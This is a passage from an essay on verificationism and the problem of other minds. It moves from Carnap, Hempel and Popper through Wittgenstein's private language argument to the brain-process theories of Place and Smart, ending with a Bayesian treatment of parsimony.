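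### Carnap's confirmability and Hempel's assessment

By 1936 Carnap had given up strict verification. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), he argued that even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies an unlimited number of predictions about future observations, so nobody can check it completely. Observers can only confirm it more and more, as they can a law. Carnap thought the decision to accept it was partly practical, although the observations leave almost no room for choice when the paper is in plain view.

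He then distinguished two properties of sentences. A sentence is *confirmable* if we know which observations would count for or against it. It is *testable* if we also know how to bring such observations about. He adopted the mildest requirement of those he considered, that every factual sentence be confirmable.

Carnap also disagreed with Schlick about what makes verification possible. He agreed that "rivers flow uphill" is meaningful, but his reason was that people can physically check it with surveying instruments, not that the event is logically possible. By Carnap's standard, Schlick's imagined case of seeing through a friend's eyes could give meaning to "her green looks like my red" only if the laws of nature allow somebody to make that comparison. Whether the sentence is meaningful would then depend partly on physiology, which Schlick had wanted to avoid.

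In 1950 Hempel judged it "useless" to keep looking for a criterion that sorts the individual sentences of an ordinary language by their deductive relations to observation sentences, since every such criterion would exclude too much, include too much, or both. He suggested instead specifying a language whose vocabulary would consist of logical words, terms for observable characteristics, and whatever we can define from these. A sentence would be meaningful if we could translate it into that language. "The Absolute is perfect" then fails because the language has no words for it, and so does any sentence that joins it to a meaningful one with "and".

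Whether the hypothesis of swapped colours can be translated depends on the basic vocabulary. Hempel considered a vocabulary containing only terms for the observable features of physical objects, in which it's hard to see how to define "the way red looks to you". He also mentioned a vocabulary of terms for sensations, in which it might be possible. So Hempel's criterion can't settle the dispute about private experience, because the disputants would disagree about which vocabulary to start with. Hempel also found that some scientific terms, including those for dispositions and theoretical entities, are hard to define from observable features. According to Uebel, Hempel came to think that only larger stretches of discourse or whole theories have empirical meaning.

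### Testability without meaninglessness

The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper had avoided most of these problems in 1934 by proposing falsifiability as a way to distinguish science from everything else. On this view, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Ayer discussed falsifiability as if Popper had meant it as a test of meaning, but Popper could say that "there is at least one red swan" is unfalsifiable without calling it nonsense. Similarly, the hypothesis of an undetectable swap of colours would not be scientific, but it could still be true. The falsifiability requirement is the scientific version of the testability premise, and Ayer's point that refutation depends on background assumptions still applies to it.

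The American philosopher Elliott Sober keeps testability apart from meaning too. He thinks that the untestable sentence "undetectable angels exist" cannot be gibberish, since we know what it says and how it relates logically to other statements. He also holds that testing always sets one hypothesis against another. Suppose the hypothesis is that Ann's reds and greens are swapped. It is easy to test against the hypothesis that she is red-green colour-blind, because it predicts that she will sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour. The same experiment cannot test it against the hypothesis that her colours match Ben's. Whether the swap hypothesis is testable therefore depends on which rival it is compared with.

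Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, reports Sober's view but tries to rescue the version of the criterion that concerns meaning. He starts from the theory that the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the beliefs of someone who accepts it. He represents beliefs as probabilities, so an observation E confirms a sentence A when P(A | E) is greater than P(A), and disconfirms it when P(A | E) is less. If E raises the probability of A, then accepting A also raises the probability of E. So if no observation could confirm or disconfirm a sentence, accepting it would change nobody's expectations about observations. Leitgeb calls a sentence meaningful if some observation would confirm or disconfirm it, relative to a chosen language and a chosen range of reasonable probabilities.

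Leitgeb's criterion gives different answers about Ann and Ben for different people. If a community thinks a swap less likely after learning that Ann's eyes and brain are like Ben's, then "Ann's colours are swapped" is meaningful in that community. The sentence is meaningless for people who think that no observation bears on the matter. Leitgeb accepts that his criterion is relative in this way and more modest than the original. If someone counts anatomy as evidence, the criterion therefore can't show them that the question about Ann's colours is meaningless.

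The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Leitgeb discusses, thought that the positivists had found a truth about knowledge and mistaken it for one about meaning. His view is close to the evidential version, which avoids all the objections to Ayer's criterion.

### The spaceship that has passed out of reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, takes a middle position. In his 2007 essay "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", he advised readers to ask which experiences each of their beliefs leads them to expect. Someone who drops a bowling ball from a 120-metre building and knows the strength of gravity expects to hear the crash about five seconds later. This sounds like Peirce's maxim, but in "No Logical Positivist I" (2008) Yudkowsky denied that untestable claims are generally meaningless. Nobody could detect a chocolate cake that formed in the centre of the Sun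 and dissolved, but we understand the claim that there was one because we know what cakes and the Sun are, and we can say that it is almost certainly false.

His other example, from "Belief in the Implied Invisible", also of 2008, is a spaceship that leaves at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant supercluster. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, signals the ship sends after a certain time can never reach us. No observation on Earth could then favour "the ship is still travelling" over "the ship has vanished". Yudkowsky thinks these are plainly different hypotheses, and that people deciding whether to send the ship have reason to care which is true. We believe the ship carries on because this follows from laws we have tested on things within reach, whereas its vanishing would need an extra law.

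A strict verificationist can reply that all of this concerns our model of the world. If one model includes the ship after it has passed out of reach and another omits it, but both predict the same experiences, there is no further question about which is correct. The first model is simpler, but that only makes it more convenient. On this view a belief is true if it fits the experiences that actually occur, and saying that the ship "really exists" adds nothing. The verificationist has to say the same about whether other people have inner experiences, and so needs an account of why it is good to help them that does not depend on those experiences.

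Critics argue that verificationism makes meaning depend on accidents. If I roll a die, see a six, and then lose all memory and every trace of the result, "It landed on six" can no longer be tested, but it seems strange to say that it has lost its meaning. They also say that a real world outside our models would explain why prediction works, which verificationism does not explain. A verificationist who claims that nothing exists beyond the model, instead of declining to discuss it, makes the kind of metaphysical claim that the principle forbids.

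The ship's passengers can observe that it is still travelling, but they can't tell us. If their observations count as possible observations, the hypothesis that the ship survives is verifiable even under a strict criterion, and the example is a problem only for people who exclude observations made away from Earth. Similarly, the hypothesis that Ben has a toothache is untestable only under Carnap's 1932 restriction to the speaker's own record.

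The comparison is weaker when we try to decide what Ben feels. Physicists have used countless objects to test the laws that keep the ship going. If laws connect brain processes with the way colours look, each of us can check them directly only in ourselves. To use anyone else's results, we have to assume that their reports describe experiences like our own.

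## 1953 to 1971: Wittgenstein's argument against a private language

Lewis assumed that he knew what he meant by his own toothache, and asked only whether he could mean the same thing by somebody else's. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked that assumption. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, he argued that if a sensation were private in the way philosophers often suppose, even the person who had it could not name it. This threatens first-person tests as well as public ones, since someone who can't name a sensation can't record that it has come back.

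Wittgenstein used "private language" to mean a language whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. A secret code doesn't qualify, because other people can learn to read it. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, gives the example of the seventeenth-century diarist Samuel Pepys, whose coded writing was eventually read by others. Law adds that Locke seems committed to the view that everybody speaks a private language, because Locke thought words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, hidden from everyone else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, Stewart Candlish and George Wrisley suggest that Wittgenstein's likely inspiration was Bertrand Russell's 1918 claim that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would be largely private to one speaker.

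Wittgenstein didn't think that ordinary pains are private in this sense. He answered the claim that only I can know I am in pain by saying that other people very often know it, as the word "know" is normally used. He answered the claim that nobody else can have my pain by saying that two people can have the same pain, if it makes sense to call their pains the same at all. His argument concerns sensations as some philosophers describe them, with no essential connection to crying, wincing or anything else other people can observe.

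### The sensation diary

In remark 258 Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a sensation that comes and goes. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The diarist has the sensation, writes "S", and plans to write "S" again whenever it recurs.
2. The diarist can't define "S" in words, because other people could then understand it.
3. Instead, the diarist concentrates on the sensation while writing the sign, as if pointing to it inwardly.
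4. Pointing defines a sign only if it settles how to use the sign afterwards. So the diarist must remember the connection between "S" and the sensation correctly.
5. Some days later the diarist has a sensation that seems to be S again. Nothing distinguishes its being S from its seeming to be S. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that means there is no such thing as being right here.
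6. A sign that nobody can use rightly or wrongly has no meaning, so "S" is an idle mark.

Law contrasts this with someone who defines "puce" by a piece of coloured card and puts the card in a drawer. If they later wonder whether a curtain is puce, they can check it against the card. The diarist has only the memory of the first sensation. Wittgenstein compared checking one memory by another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports were true.

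In remark 270 the diarist discovers that an instrument shows a rise in blood pressure whenever S occurs. "S" now has a use, because the diarist can predict the rise without the instrument. But it no longer matters whether the diarist recognises the sensation correctly, as long as the predictions are right. Candlish and Wrisley conclude that "S" has acquired a public meaning, perhaps "the sensation of my blood pressure rising".

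Ann's overnight swap is more like this case than like the diary. She says in English that the grass looks red, she hesitates at traffic lights, and Ben can see that she is astonished, so the argument gives no reason to call her report meaningless. But it bears on a swap that not even Ann notices. If her colour experiences and her memories of them changed together, "the grass looks different to her now" would describe a difference that affects nothing she says or thinks.

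### The beetle in the box

In remark 293, Wittgenstein imagines a group of people who each have a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing. Wittgenstein thought that if these people still had a use for the word "beetle", it would not be as the name of the thing in the box, because the contents make no difference to how they use the word.

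Wittgenstein wrote that the object drops out as irrelevant if we take a word for a sensation to work as a label on an object. He was rejecting this model of how the word works, not denying that sensations exist. When an imaginary opponent accuses him of treating the sensation as a nothing, he replies that it is "not a something, but not a nothing either". He also denied that he was a behaviourist in disguise, though not everyone believed him. Coelho (2009), in *The Private Language Argument*, discusses articles by C. W. K. Mundle and L. C. Holborow on whether the argument is behaviourist.

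The beetle story is about what a shared word means. It doesn't show that any box is empty, or that there is no difference between a full box and an empty one. Even if the word "beetle" means the same in both cases, concluding that there is no difference between them requires something like the meaning version of the testability premise. The comparison also leaves out what pains seem to do. A beetle does nothing in its box, whereas a pain seems to make people wince and say "pain". If the contents of the boxes caused people to talk as they do, the contents would not obviously be irrelevant.

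### Criteria

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm, a friend and former student of Wittgenstein, reviewed the *Investigations* in 1954. According to Candlish and Wrisley, readers commonly took his review as an accurate account of Wittgenstein's views, and many of the later "refutations" targeted it. Malcolm concluded from the diary that if nobody can learn what "pain" means by attending to their own case, the word must get its meaning partly from the behaviour and circumstances that lead us to say other people are in pain. Wittgenstein had written that an inner process "stands in need of outward criteria".

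Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor, two American critics of the doctrine, used basketball to explain what a criterion is. A spectator who has left their seat may learn from the crowd's roar that the home team has scored. The roar is a *symptom*, which the spectator has learned from experience to associate with scoring. The ball's going through the hoop is a *criterion*, because the rules of the game make it count as scoring. Someone learning what a basket is has to learn about the hoop but not about the roar. A criterion can be met without a score, since the ball may be out of play when it goes through the hoop. A team can also score without the criterion being met, as when a defender illegally knocks away a falling shot.

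Groaning is a criterion of pain if the meaning of "pain" itself entitles us, in normal circumstances, to say that someone who groans is in pain. Anyone who accepts that a person is groaning but denies that they are in pain has to point to something abnormal, for example that the person is acting in a play. This is weaker than Carnap's 1932 view that "A is excited" simply reports the state of A's body.

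Chihara and Fodor reconstruct the argument that there must be such criteria. To establish that a high blood alcohol level is a sign of drunkenness, somebody must have compared people's blood tests with whether they were drunk, and so must have had another way of telling who was drunk. If that way also relied on an observed correlation, it required a further way, and so on. The chain has to end in something that counts as a sign of drunkenness because of what the word means. For other people's pain, behaviour seems to be the only thing that could end the chain.

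A sceptic can answer that we then have no idea whether others are in pain. Wittgenstein thought that if so, we couldn't teach a child the word "toothache", because no adult could tell when to apply it or whether the child had understood. The sceptic may insist, as Lewis did, that "he is in pain" still has a clear meaning, which is that he has what I have so often had. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as here when it is five o'clock here. We know what "the same time" means where we use clocks, but we can't learn from this explanation what it means on the sun. Schlick had used Einstein's treatment of distant events to make much the same point about two people's experiences of green.

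Malcolm applied the doctrine to dreams in *Dreaming* (1959), with results that Chihara and Fodor found hard to believe. If a person's waking report is the criterion of their having dreamt, the ordinary concept of dreaming does not determine how long a dream lasted, and researchers who time dreams by recording brain waves have changed the meaning of "dream". This view also makes it unclear what people could mean when they say that Jones has completely forgotten last night's dream.

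### Whether the argument depends on a verification principle

The diary argument depends heavily on step 5, which concludes that there is nothing for the diarist to get right because the diarist has no way to check. In *Private Languages* (1964), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that this step, in Malcolm's version, depends on the premise that a sign names a kind of thing only if it is possible to find out whether something is of that kind. This is a verification principle applied to words instead of sentences. If she is right, the argument is no more secure than the principle, which few philosophers still accepted by 1964. A 1971 collection edited by O. R. Jones paired an article by Thomson with one by the English philosopher Anthony Kenny in a chapter called "The Verification Principle and the Private Language Argument".

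Barry Stroud's "Transcendental Arguments" (1968), which cites Thomson's paper, made a broader complaint. A transcendental argument starts from something a sceptic can't deny, such as that we talk meaningfully about sensations. It then claims that this would be impossible unless something else were true, such as that we can sometimes know what others feel. Stroud objected that such arguments show at most that we have to believe the further claim, or that it has to seem true to us. To conclude that it is true, one must add that we couldn't talk meaningfully about such things unless we could tell whether we were right. This is again a verification principle, and anyone entitled to it could use it directly against the sceptic.

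In some cases, a person also seems able to follow a rule after losing every way to check their use of it. Law describes a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks he briefly doubts whether "!" marks days with a rat or days without one. He wrote down no definition and has nobody to ask. Yet if he has used the sign consistently, he has been following a rule, and would still be following it if he wrote "!" when the next rat appeared. Hardy (1974), in *Subjective Experiences*, adds that even if the idea of correctness depends on checks being available in general, it can apply in particular cases that lack them. Once memory has proved reliable about public things, we can trust it about private ones. Defenders of Wittgenstein's argument answer that the prisoner's sign is about rats, and that other people could have watched him use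 it. This is true, but it is not clear why it matters unless one already thinks that a rule requires a possible check.

### Fixing a meaning and remembering it

Kenny pointed out that critics and defenders had both taken step 4 to be about memory for facts. They supposed that the diarist must write "S" only when S is really there, and argued about whether memory is good enough for that. But in Wittgenstein's text the diarist has to remember what "S" *means*. Candlish and Wrisley think Kenny was right about this but still relied too much on the weakness of memory. In their view, the diarist never gives "S" a meaning to remember or forget.

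They ask what the diarist could mean by "S" on the second occasion. One answer is "the sort of sensation I am having now". But then the same sensation gives the judgement its meaning and makes it true, so the diarist can't be wrong and has not made a judgement at all. The other answer is "the sensation I named before". This assumes that the diarist did name something. Even a reliable memory has to be of something that happened independently of it, so remembering the naming can't make it have happened.

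The original naming might have failed because pointing alone may not settle what a word means. Wittgenstein discussed someone who points to a pencil and says "This is tove". The word could mean *pencil*, *yellow* or *wooden*, and Law adds *located in the Northern Hemisphere*. With public words, our existing vocabulary of colours, materials and tools makes clear which is meant. The diarist can't even specify that "S" names a sensation, since "sensation" is a word of our common language. Law objects that at best this shows that no language can start with pointing. Public language must have started some other way, and Law sees no reason why a private one could not start that way too.

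This version doesn't require that anyone can find out whether today's sensation is S, so Thomson's charge doesn't obviously apply to it. Its weak point is the assumption that sensations don't come already sorted. If all itches resemble one another whatever anybody calls them, attending to an itch might be enough to pick out its kind. Candlish and Wrisley regard this as the illusion that Wittgenstein wanted to dispel, but many people will find it plausible. Physicalists have a particular reason to, because the diarist's nervous system might group some sensations together and separate them from others, which would make some uses of "S" correct whether or not the diarist could check them. But a physiologist could then discover what "S" means, so its meaning would not be private in Wittgenstein's sense.

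The American philosopher Saul Kripke offered a very different reading in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He treated the diary problem as a special case of a problem about all meaning. Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57. What makes it true that by "plus" I have always meant addition, and not "quus", which gives the same answers when both numbers are below 57 but otherwise gives 5? My past sums fit both, and any instruction I gave myself could be reinterpreted in the same way. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about me settles what I meant. We can still say that someone means addition, but we are justified in saying so because their answers agree with the community's. On this reading, a private language is impossible because its speaker has no community to agree with.

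Kripke's sceptic claims that even an omniscient being would not find the missing fact, so he does not exclude it merely because nobody could observe it. To that extent the argument avoids verificationism, but only by making the meaning of public words as doubtful as that of "S". Candlish and Wrisley also doubt that the argument is Wittgenstein's, since he called the paradox a misunderstanding in the paragraph after he stated it. Kripke's reading would also make the diary passage superfluous.

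The argument may also rule out too much. Someone isolated from birth on an island might invent signs for birds and tides that nobody else in fact understands. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, thinks that such contingently private languages help to show that the argument of remark 258 fails. Candlish and Wrisley reply that the islander, unlike the diarist, lives in a world that doesn't depend on the islander's impressions of it, so there can be facts about which sign went with which bird.

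### Pain as an explanation of behaviour

Chihara and Fodor accepted that we need evidence to know that other people are in pain, but denied that this evidence must rest on criteria. In *Operationalism and ordinary language* (1965), they argued that Wittgenstein had overlooked a kind of justification common in science. In a cloud chamber, a thin trail of vapour shows that a charged particle has passed. The trail isn't a criterion, because C. T. R. Wilson, who invented the chamber, wasn't explaining what "charged particle" means when he treated trails as evidence of particles. Nor did anyone observe particles separately and find that trails accompanied them. Physicists accept the connection because the particle hypothesis explains the trails, has led to other successful predictions, and has no comparably good rival.

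Chihara and Fodor thought that other people's pain is like a particle in physics, which we infer because it explains what we observe. Pain explains why people groan, avoid hot stoves, take aspirin and ask to be left alone, and why these things go together. A child who learns the word "pain" acquires a network of ideas about injuries, desires, motives and actions. To the objection that nobody teaches children anything so complicated, Chihara and Fodor replied that nobody teaches them the rules of grammar either. Their account also makes sense of the research on dreams. Scientists expected brain waves to match dream reports before they had observed any match, because they took both to be effects of the same event. If only criteria and observed correlations could justify an expectation, this one would have been irrational.

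This differs from the argument from analogy, which Carnap had rejected. Wittgenstein had asked how anyone could generalise from one case so irresponsibly, and Hardy answered that "it cannot be irresponsible to do one's best". Chihara and Fodor don't need that answer, since on their view a clever child who had never dreamt could work out what dreams are from how they help explain what sleepers do and say.

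The American philosopher Hilary Putnam also attacked the link between pain and behaviour. His *Brains and Behavior* (1965) compared pain to polio. Doctors decided that some patients with all the textbook symptoms did not have polio, because the virus was absent. So "polio" had meant the disease that normally caused the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Putnam argued that "pain" similarly means the condition that normally causes wincing and groaning, and that this condition can occur without them.

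To show this, Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it but have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, never to wince, scream or sweat. They will admit in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. After millions of years, their children are born speaking the language and sharing the community's values, so not even babies cry. The people of a more extreme "X-world" won't even admit to having pains and pretend not to know the word. If the story makes sense, "X has a pain" doesn't entail anything about how X behaves, or even about how X normally behaves.

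Putnam expected the reply that his story is untestable, and therefore absurd, because nobody could tell X-worlders from people who really don't know what pain is. He answered that one can't tell them apart by their behaviour, but that one might by examining their brains. He admitted that it would not be enough to find the electrical pattern that goes with pain in ordinary humans, because X-worlders may not be ordinary. But if scientists found that a simple scheme decoded human brain waves into the person's unspoken thoughts, and then that it decoded the waves from X-worlders into coherent English complaints about pain, chance would not explain the result. He argued that we would then have the same kind of reason to believe that X-worlders are in pain as we have to believe that there is cadmium in the sun, which we infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight without going there.

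The test could also give the opposite result. Putnam imagined further waves, found only in X-worlders, which decoded into gloating over how well they had fooled the Earthlings. That would be a reason to doubt that their brains work like ours. So he was relying on a rule of method, not on a definition that anyone whose brain resembles a suffering human's is in pain. The rule is that if an organism matches a human in pain in every respect known to be relevant, and there is no reason to suspect unknown differences, we should not postulate any.

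A follower of Wittgenstein can accept much of this. Putnam distinguishes the conditions for talking about pain as we do from the conditions for there being pain. We may have learned the word "pain" among people who wince and then applied it to X-worlders. Putnam also supposes that the X-worlders' children are born knowing the word, which avoids the question of how a community of only X-worlders could teach it. His case is a stronger objection to Malcolm's claim about what pain requires than to Wittgenstein's claim about how we learn to talk about it.

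### What a physicalist gains and loses

A common objection to physicalism is to attend to a pain and say, "By 'pain' I mean *this*, and no physical description includes it." If the diary argument works, a physicalist can reply that attending to the pain names nothing unless the sensation is connected with the body and with a shared way of talking. It would also follow that no one can use such private names to say that Ann's red is Ben's green. But this only removes one way of stating the objection. It doesn't show that pains are physical, and Wittgenstein did not think he was defending a theory of that sort.

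The argument also causes trouble for identity theorists, who take "pain" to refer to a brain process. If "pain" doesn't label an inner object, it is unclear what the brain process is identical with. Smart replied that we can report what goes on in us by comparing it with what goes on when we perceive public things. Wittgenstein also remarked that nobody learns what it means to say the alphabet silently by looking at events in the larynx or the brain, so these events can't be the criterion for it. If a new criterion brings a new concept, a scientist who proposed to identify pains by brain scans would be changing the subject, as Malcolm said of the dream researchers. Identity theorists want to say instead that the scientist has found out what pain is, as earlier scientists found out what lightning is.

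A physicalist can avoid these problems by following Chihara, Fodor and Putnam, who treat pains as inner causes that we infer from their effects. Fodor later wrote that "confusing mentalism with dualism is the original sin of the Wittgensteinian tradition" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*). By mentalism he meant explaining behaviour by mental states, which may be physical. But a physicalist who takes this view can no longer quickly dismiss the possibility of swapped colours. If Ann's and Ben's experiences of red cause the same words and choices, explaining their behaviour by those experiences doesn't settle whether the experiences are alike.

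## 1956 to 1970: whether the brain-process theory and dualism make different predictions

About a decade before Chihara, Fodor and Putnam argued that pains are inner causes of behaviour, the British psychologist and philosopher U. T. Place asked what such inner events might be. Most physicalists of the time were behaviourists, who took an itch to be an urge to scratch. Place agreed with them about knowing, believing and wanting, but he took pains, dreams, after-images and the way things look to be events inside a person and "in some sense private". In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), he argued that someone can accept such events without becoming a dualist, because they may be brain processes. He called the claim that they are brain processes a reasonable scientific hypothesis, like the hypothesis that lightning is a motion of electric charges.

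### Place's rule for counting one event

Place accepted that "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, so it is not a contradiction to say that someone is in pain while nothing is going on in their head. He distinguished "a square is an equilateral rectangle", which is true by definition, from "his table is an old packing case", which we have to find out by looking. He meant "consciousness is a brain process" as a statement of the second kind.

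Place needed a rule for when two sets of observations are observations of the same event. Correlation isn't enough, since the tides keep step with the phases of the moon, but a record of tides isn't a record of the moon. His rule was that the event is the same when the scientific observations, together with a theory, explain why people make the everyday observations. A motion of charges through the air produces the light that leads a witness to report a flash, so the lightning is the motion of charges. The moon explains the tides, but it doesn't directly explain the measurements someone makes with a tide gauge. So to show that consciousness is a brain process, physiologists would have to use brain processes to explain why people report the experiences they do.

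The physiologist Charles Sherrington thought that brain processes could not explain experience. He could trace the physical chain from sunlight to the eye to the brain, but he also saw a bright disc in a domed sky, an experience in which he found no hint of a brain. Place thought Sherrington had committed the *phenomenological fallacy*, his name for the mistake of supposing that people who describe how things look are describing objects on an inner screen. On Place's account, someone who reports a green after-image is saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a patch of green light, and nothing in their brain is green. To explain why a stationary light seems to move, the physiologist only has to show that the brain is doing what it normally does when a light really moves.

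Herbert Feigl, a former member of the Vienna Circle, reached a similar view independently and published it in 1958. Place (1969), in *Collected Papers on Brain, Mind and Consciousness*, recalled that Feigl had started from the work of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who defined most mental terms by the behaviour of rats in mazes but admitted that he could give no account of "raw feels". Feigl identified raw feels with brain states, and compared this to identifying temperature with molecular motion. He was more cautious than Place about the role of experiment. He held that scientists could establish a strict correlation between raw feels and brain states, but that identifying the two was a matter of philosophical interpretation, and that parsimony was only one reason for doing so.

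### Smart on what sensation reports leave open

J. J. C. Smart, Place's colleague at Adelaide, was a behaviourist until he found he couldn't refute Place. His *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) answered eight objections to the new theory. The one he found hardest came from the philosopher Max Black. Black argued that even if the experience of a yellow flash is a brain process, people still have to pick it out by some feature, and that feature seems to be its yellowish look, which appears nowhere in physiology. So there may be non-physical properties even if there are no non-physical processes.

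Smart replied that a report of an after-image mentions no such property. When a person says "I see a yellowish-orange after-image", they mean roughly that "there is something going on which is like what is going on when" they are awake with their eyes open and there is a well-lit orange in front of them. He called these words *topic-neutral* because they leave open whether what is going on is physical. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that someone is in the room when that person is a doctor. The reply works only if we can notice that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect, and Smart admitted that he wasn't sure we can.

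David Chalmers later objected that this analysis is either too broad or too narrow. Many things go on in a person who sees an orange, including their heartbeat. If "something" covers all of these, the report doesn't single out the experience, and if it covers only experiences, the analysis hasn't shown that experiences are physical. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Smart answered that the report is about what *typically* goes on when one sees an orange, which excludes the heartbeat because hearts beat at other times too. This won't satisfy a critic who thinks the report is about the orange look itself.

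If Smart is right, feeling a pain doesn't reveal what sort of thing the pain is, so we can't use first-person tests to decide between the identity theory and dualism.

Smart also considered the objection that sensations are private and brain processes public. According to this objection, a person who sincerely reports an after-image can't be wrong about it, whereas a scientist looking into their brain can be. Smart replied that this reflects the rules of our language. At present the only criterion for what Smith is experiencing is what Smith says, so our rule is normally to accept Smith's report. He thought the rule might change once scientists had improved the brain-process theory and most people accepted it. Place instead argued that "it looks to me as if the oar is bent" is harder to get wrong than "the oar is bent" because it claims less. He thought a person could still get it wrong,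 because having a sensation and being aware of it are different events, and one could occur without the other. Physicalists can easily accept either sort of privacy, since it consists of a person's being better placed than others to report what is happening in them.

Wittgenstein's beetle example raised a different worry, that nobody could learn a word for something only one person can inspect. Smart answered that we learn to report experiences by learning to hold back from claims about how things actually are. A child who can already say "that is green" learns to say "that looks green" when appearances may mislead, and needs no new rule for a private object. Place agreed, and argued that a word can name a private experience even though people have to teach it through public things. An adult might explain "bowler hat" as the sort of hat Uncle George wears to the office, although Uncle George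 is not part of what the words mean. Similarly, adults can teach "pain" when a child is crying, although "pain" does not mean crying.

### Gosse's fossils

Smart disagreed with Place about whether the theory was a scientific hypothesis. He thought it was an empirical question whether sensations are processes in the brain or in the heart, liver or kidneys, and that the evidence overwhelmingly favoured the brain. But he saw "no conceivable experiment" that could decide between materialism, as he called physicalism, and epiphenomenalism.

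Smart compared the choice between the brain-process theory and dualism to one that the nineteenth-century English naturalist Philip Gosse had offered geologists. Gosse claimed that God created the earth about 4000 BC, complete with twisted strata, signs of erosion and fossils in the right layers. No evidence can count against this claim, because Gosse would expect to find everything that geologists expect. Smart pointed out that no scientist would take it seriously, because it treats the shape of every pterodactyl bone as a brute fact instead of explaining it by the animal's ancestry.

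Smart thought that dualism had the same fault. Dualists have to accept many basic laws, each linking a brain process with a sensation, that nothing else in science explains. Feigl had called the things that would hang from such laws "nomological danglers". The laws would also be strange. Smart expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but only ones relating simple things such as particles, not ones relating a simple feeling to an arrangement of billions of neurons. He admitted that his view was "largely a confession of faith".

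Polger points out in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* that Smart was rejecting verificationism. Smart called the dualist's hypothesis perfectly intelligible even though he thought no experiment could distinguish it from his own, so he rejected the meaning version of the testability premise. If he was also right that parsimony gives us reason to think dualism false, the evidential version needs qualifying, because we can have reason to believe one of two hypotheses even when no observation favors either.

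Place replied in 1960 that the issue was partly empirical. Philosophers had to settle whether his rule for counting two sets of observations as observations of one event was correct, and whether it applied to sensations. He now added that the observations must also concern the same place and time. But even if philosophers settled both questions in favour of materialism, it would remain to be seen whether any process in the body satisfied the rule, and in 1960 nobody had found one. Place wanted a process that, like awareness, takes up a small part of what reaches the senses at any moment, can also take its form from within the brain, as in dreams, and plays the part in thought that sensations seem to play. If physiologists found it, epiphenomenalists could keep their view only by rejecting the rule, so evidence could count against them in a way it never could against Gosse.

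Place thought that dualists would do better to reject the rule than to count on the research failing, and this seems right. Epiphenomenalists already expect a complete physical explanation of what people say, so they will reply that finding one explains the reports of pain but not the pain. Place's research programme therefore tests his theory against the more common kind of dualism, in which pains act on the body, but not against epiphenomenalism.

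The American philosopher David Lewis (1966) argued, without appealing to parsimony, that experiences are physical states. His first premise is that an experience is by definition whatever has certain typical causes and effects. His second is that physical states have those causes and effects. Physiologists can investigate the second premise. Epiphenomenalists reject the first because they think experiences have no effects.

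### Whether simplicity is evidence

Smart's argument works only if simpler theories are more likely to be true, not just more convenient. Sober, in *When is the simpler theory better?*, notes that simpler theories are obviously easier to remember, manipulate and test, but that it is much harder to say why simplicity should matter to what the world is like. He describes two settings in which it does matter. In one, the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable. In the other, statistical model selection, the simpler model can be expected to predict new data better. Sober's 2009 address, *Parsimony Arguments in Science and Philosophy*, asked whether either justification applies to philosophers' appeals to parsimony, including those about mind and body.

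Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, illustrates the first setting with a computer and a lamp that go off at the same moment. The power could have failed, or the bulb could have burned out and the computer crashed. A power failure is simpler and also more believable, because it would make both go off together, while two separate faults could have happened at any two times. Now suppose you left both on, spent six months in Hawaii, and came home to find them off. A power failure is still the simpler explanation, but it is now the worse one. Power failures are short, so one would have to be going on just as you walked in, while the bulb and the computer have had six months to fail. Simplicity counted in the original case only because the simpler hypothesis made what you saw more probable.

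A small calculation shows how this applies to Smart. Let I be the hypothesis that a certain pain is a certain brain state, and D the hypothesis that the pain is something non-physical that accompanies the state. Bayes' theorem tells us how evidence E should change the odds:

P(I | E) / P(D | E) = [P(I) / P(D)] × [P(E | I) / P(E | D)]

Suppose someone initially thinks I is four times as probable as D. Let E be everything that any observer could record, such as brain scans, cries and spoken reports. If D is epiphenomenalism, its supporters expect the same physical events as Smart, so P(E | I) equals P(E | D). Their ratio is 1, so the odds stay at the initial 4 to 1, however many patients the observers study.

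Next, suppose that the evidence includes the pain itself, and that D leaves open how often the pain accompanies the brain state. Each time the state occurs there is some fixed chance p that the person feels the pain, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The state occurs nine times and the person feels the pain every time. If I is true, this was certain to happen, because nothing can occur without itself. If D is true, its probability is the average of p⁹ over all values of p:

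∫₀¹ p⁹ dp = 1/10

The nine matches favour I by 10 to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 become 40 to 1, so the probability of I rises from 80% to about 98%.

If D instead includes a strict law that this brain state always produces this pain, then D also makes the nine matches certain, so the ratio is 1 again and the odds go back to 4 to 1. The dualists Smart had in mind do believe in strict laws.

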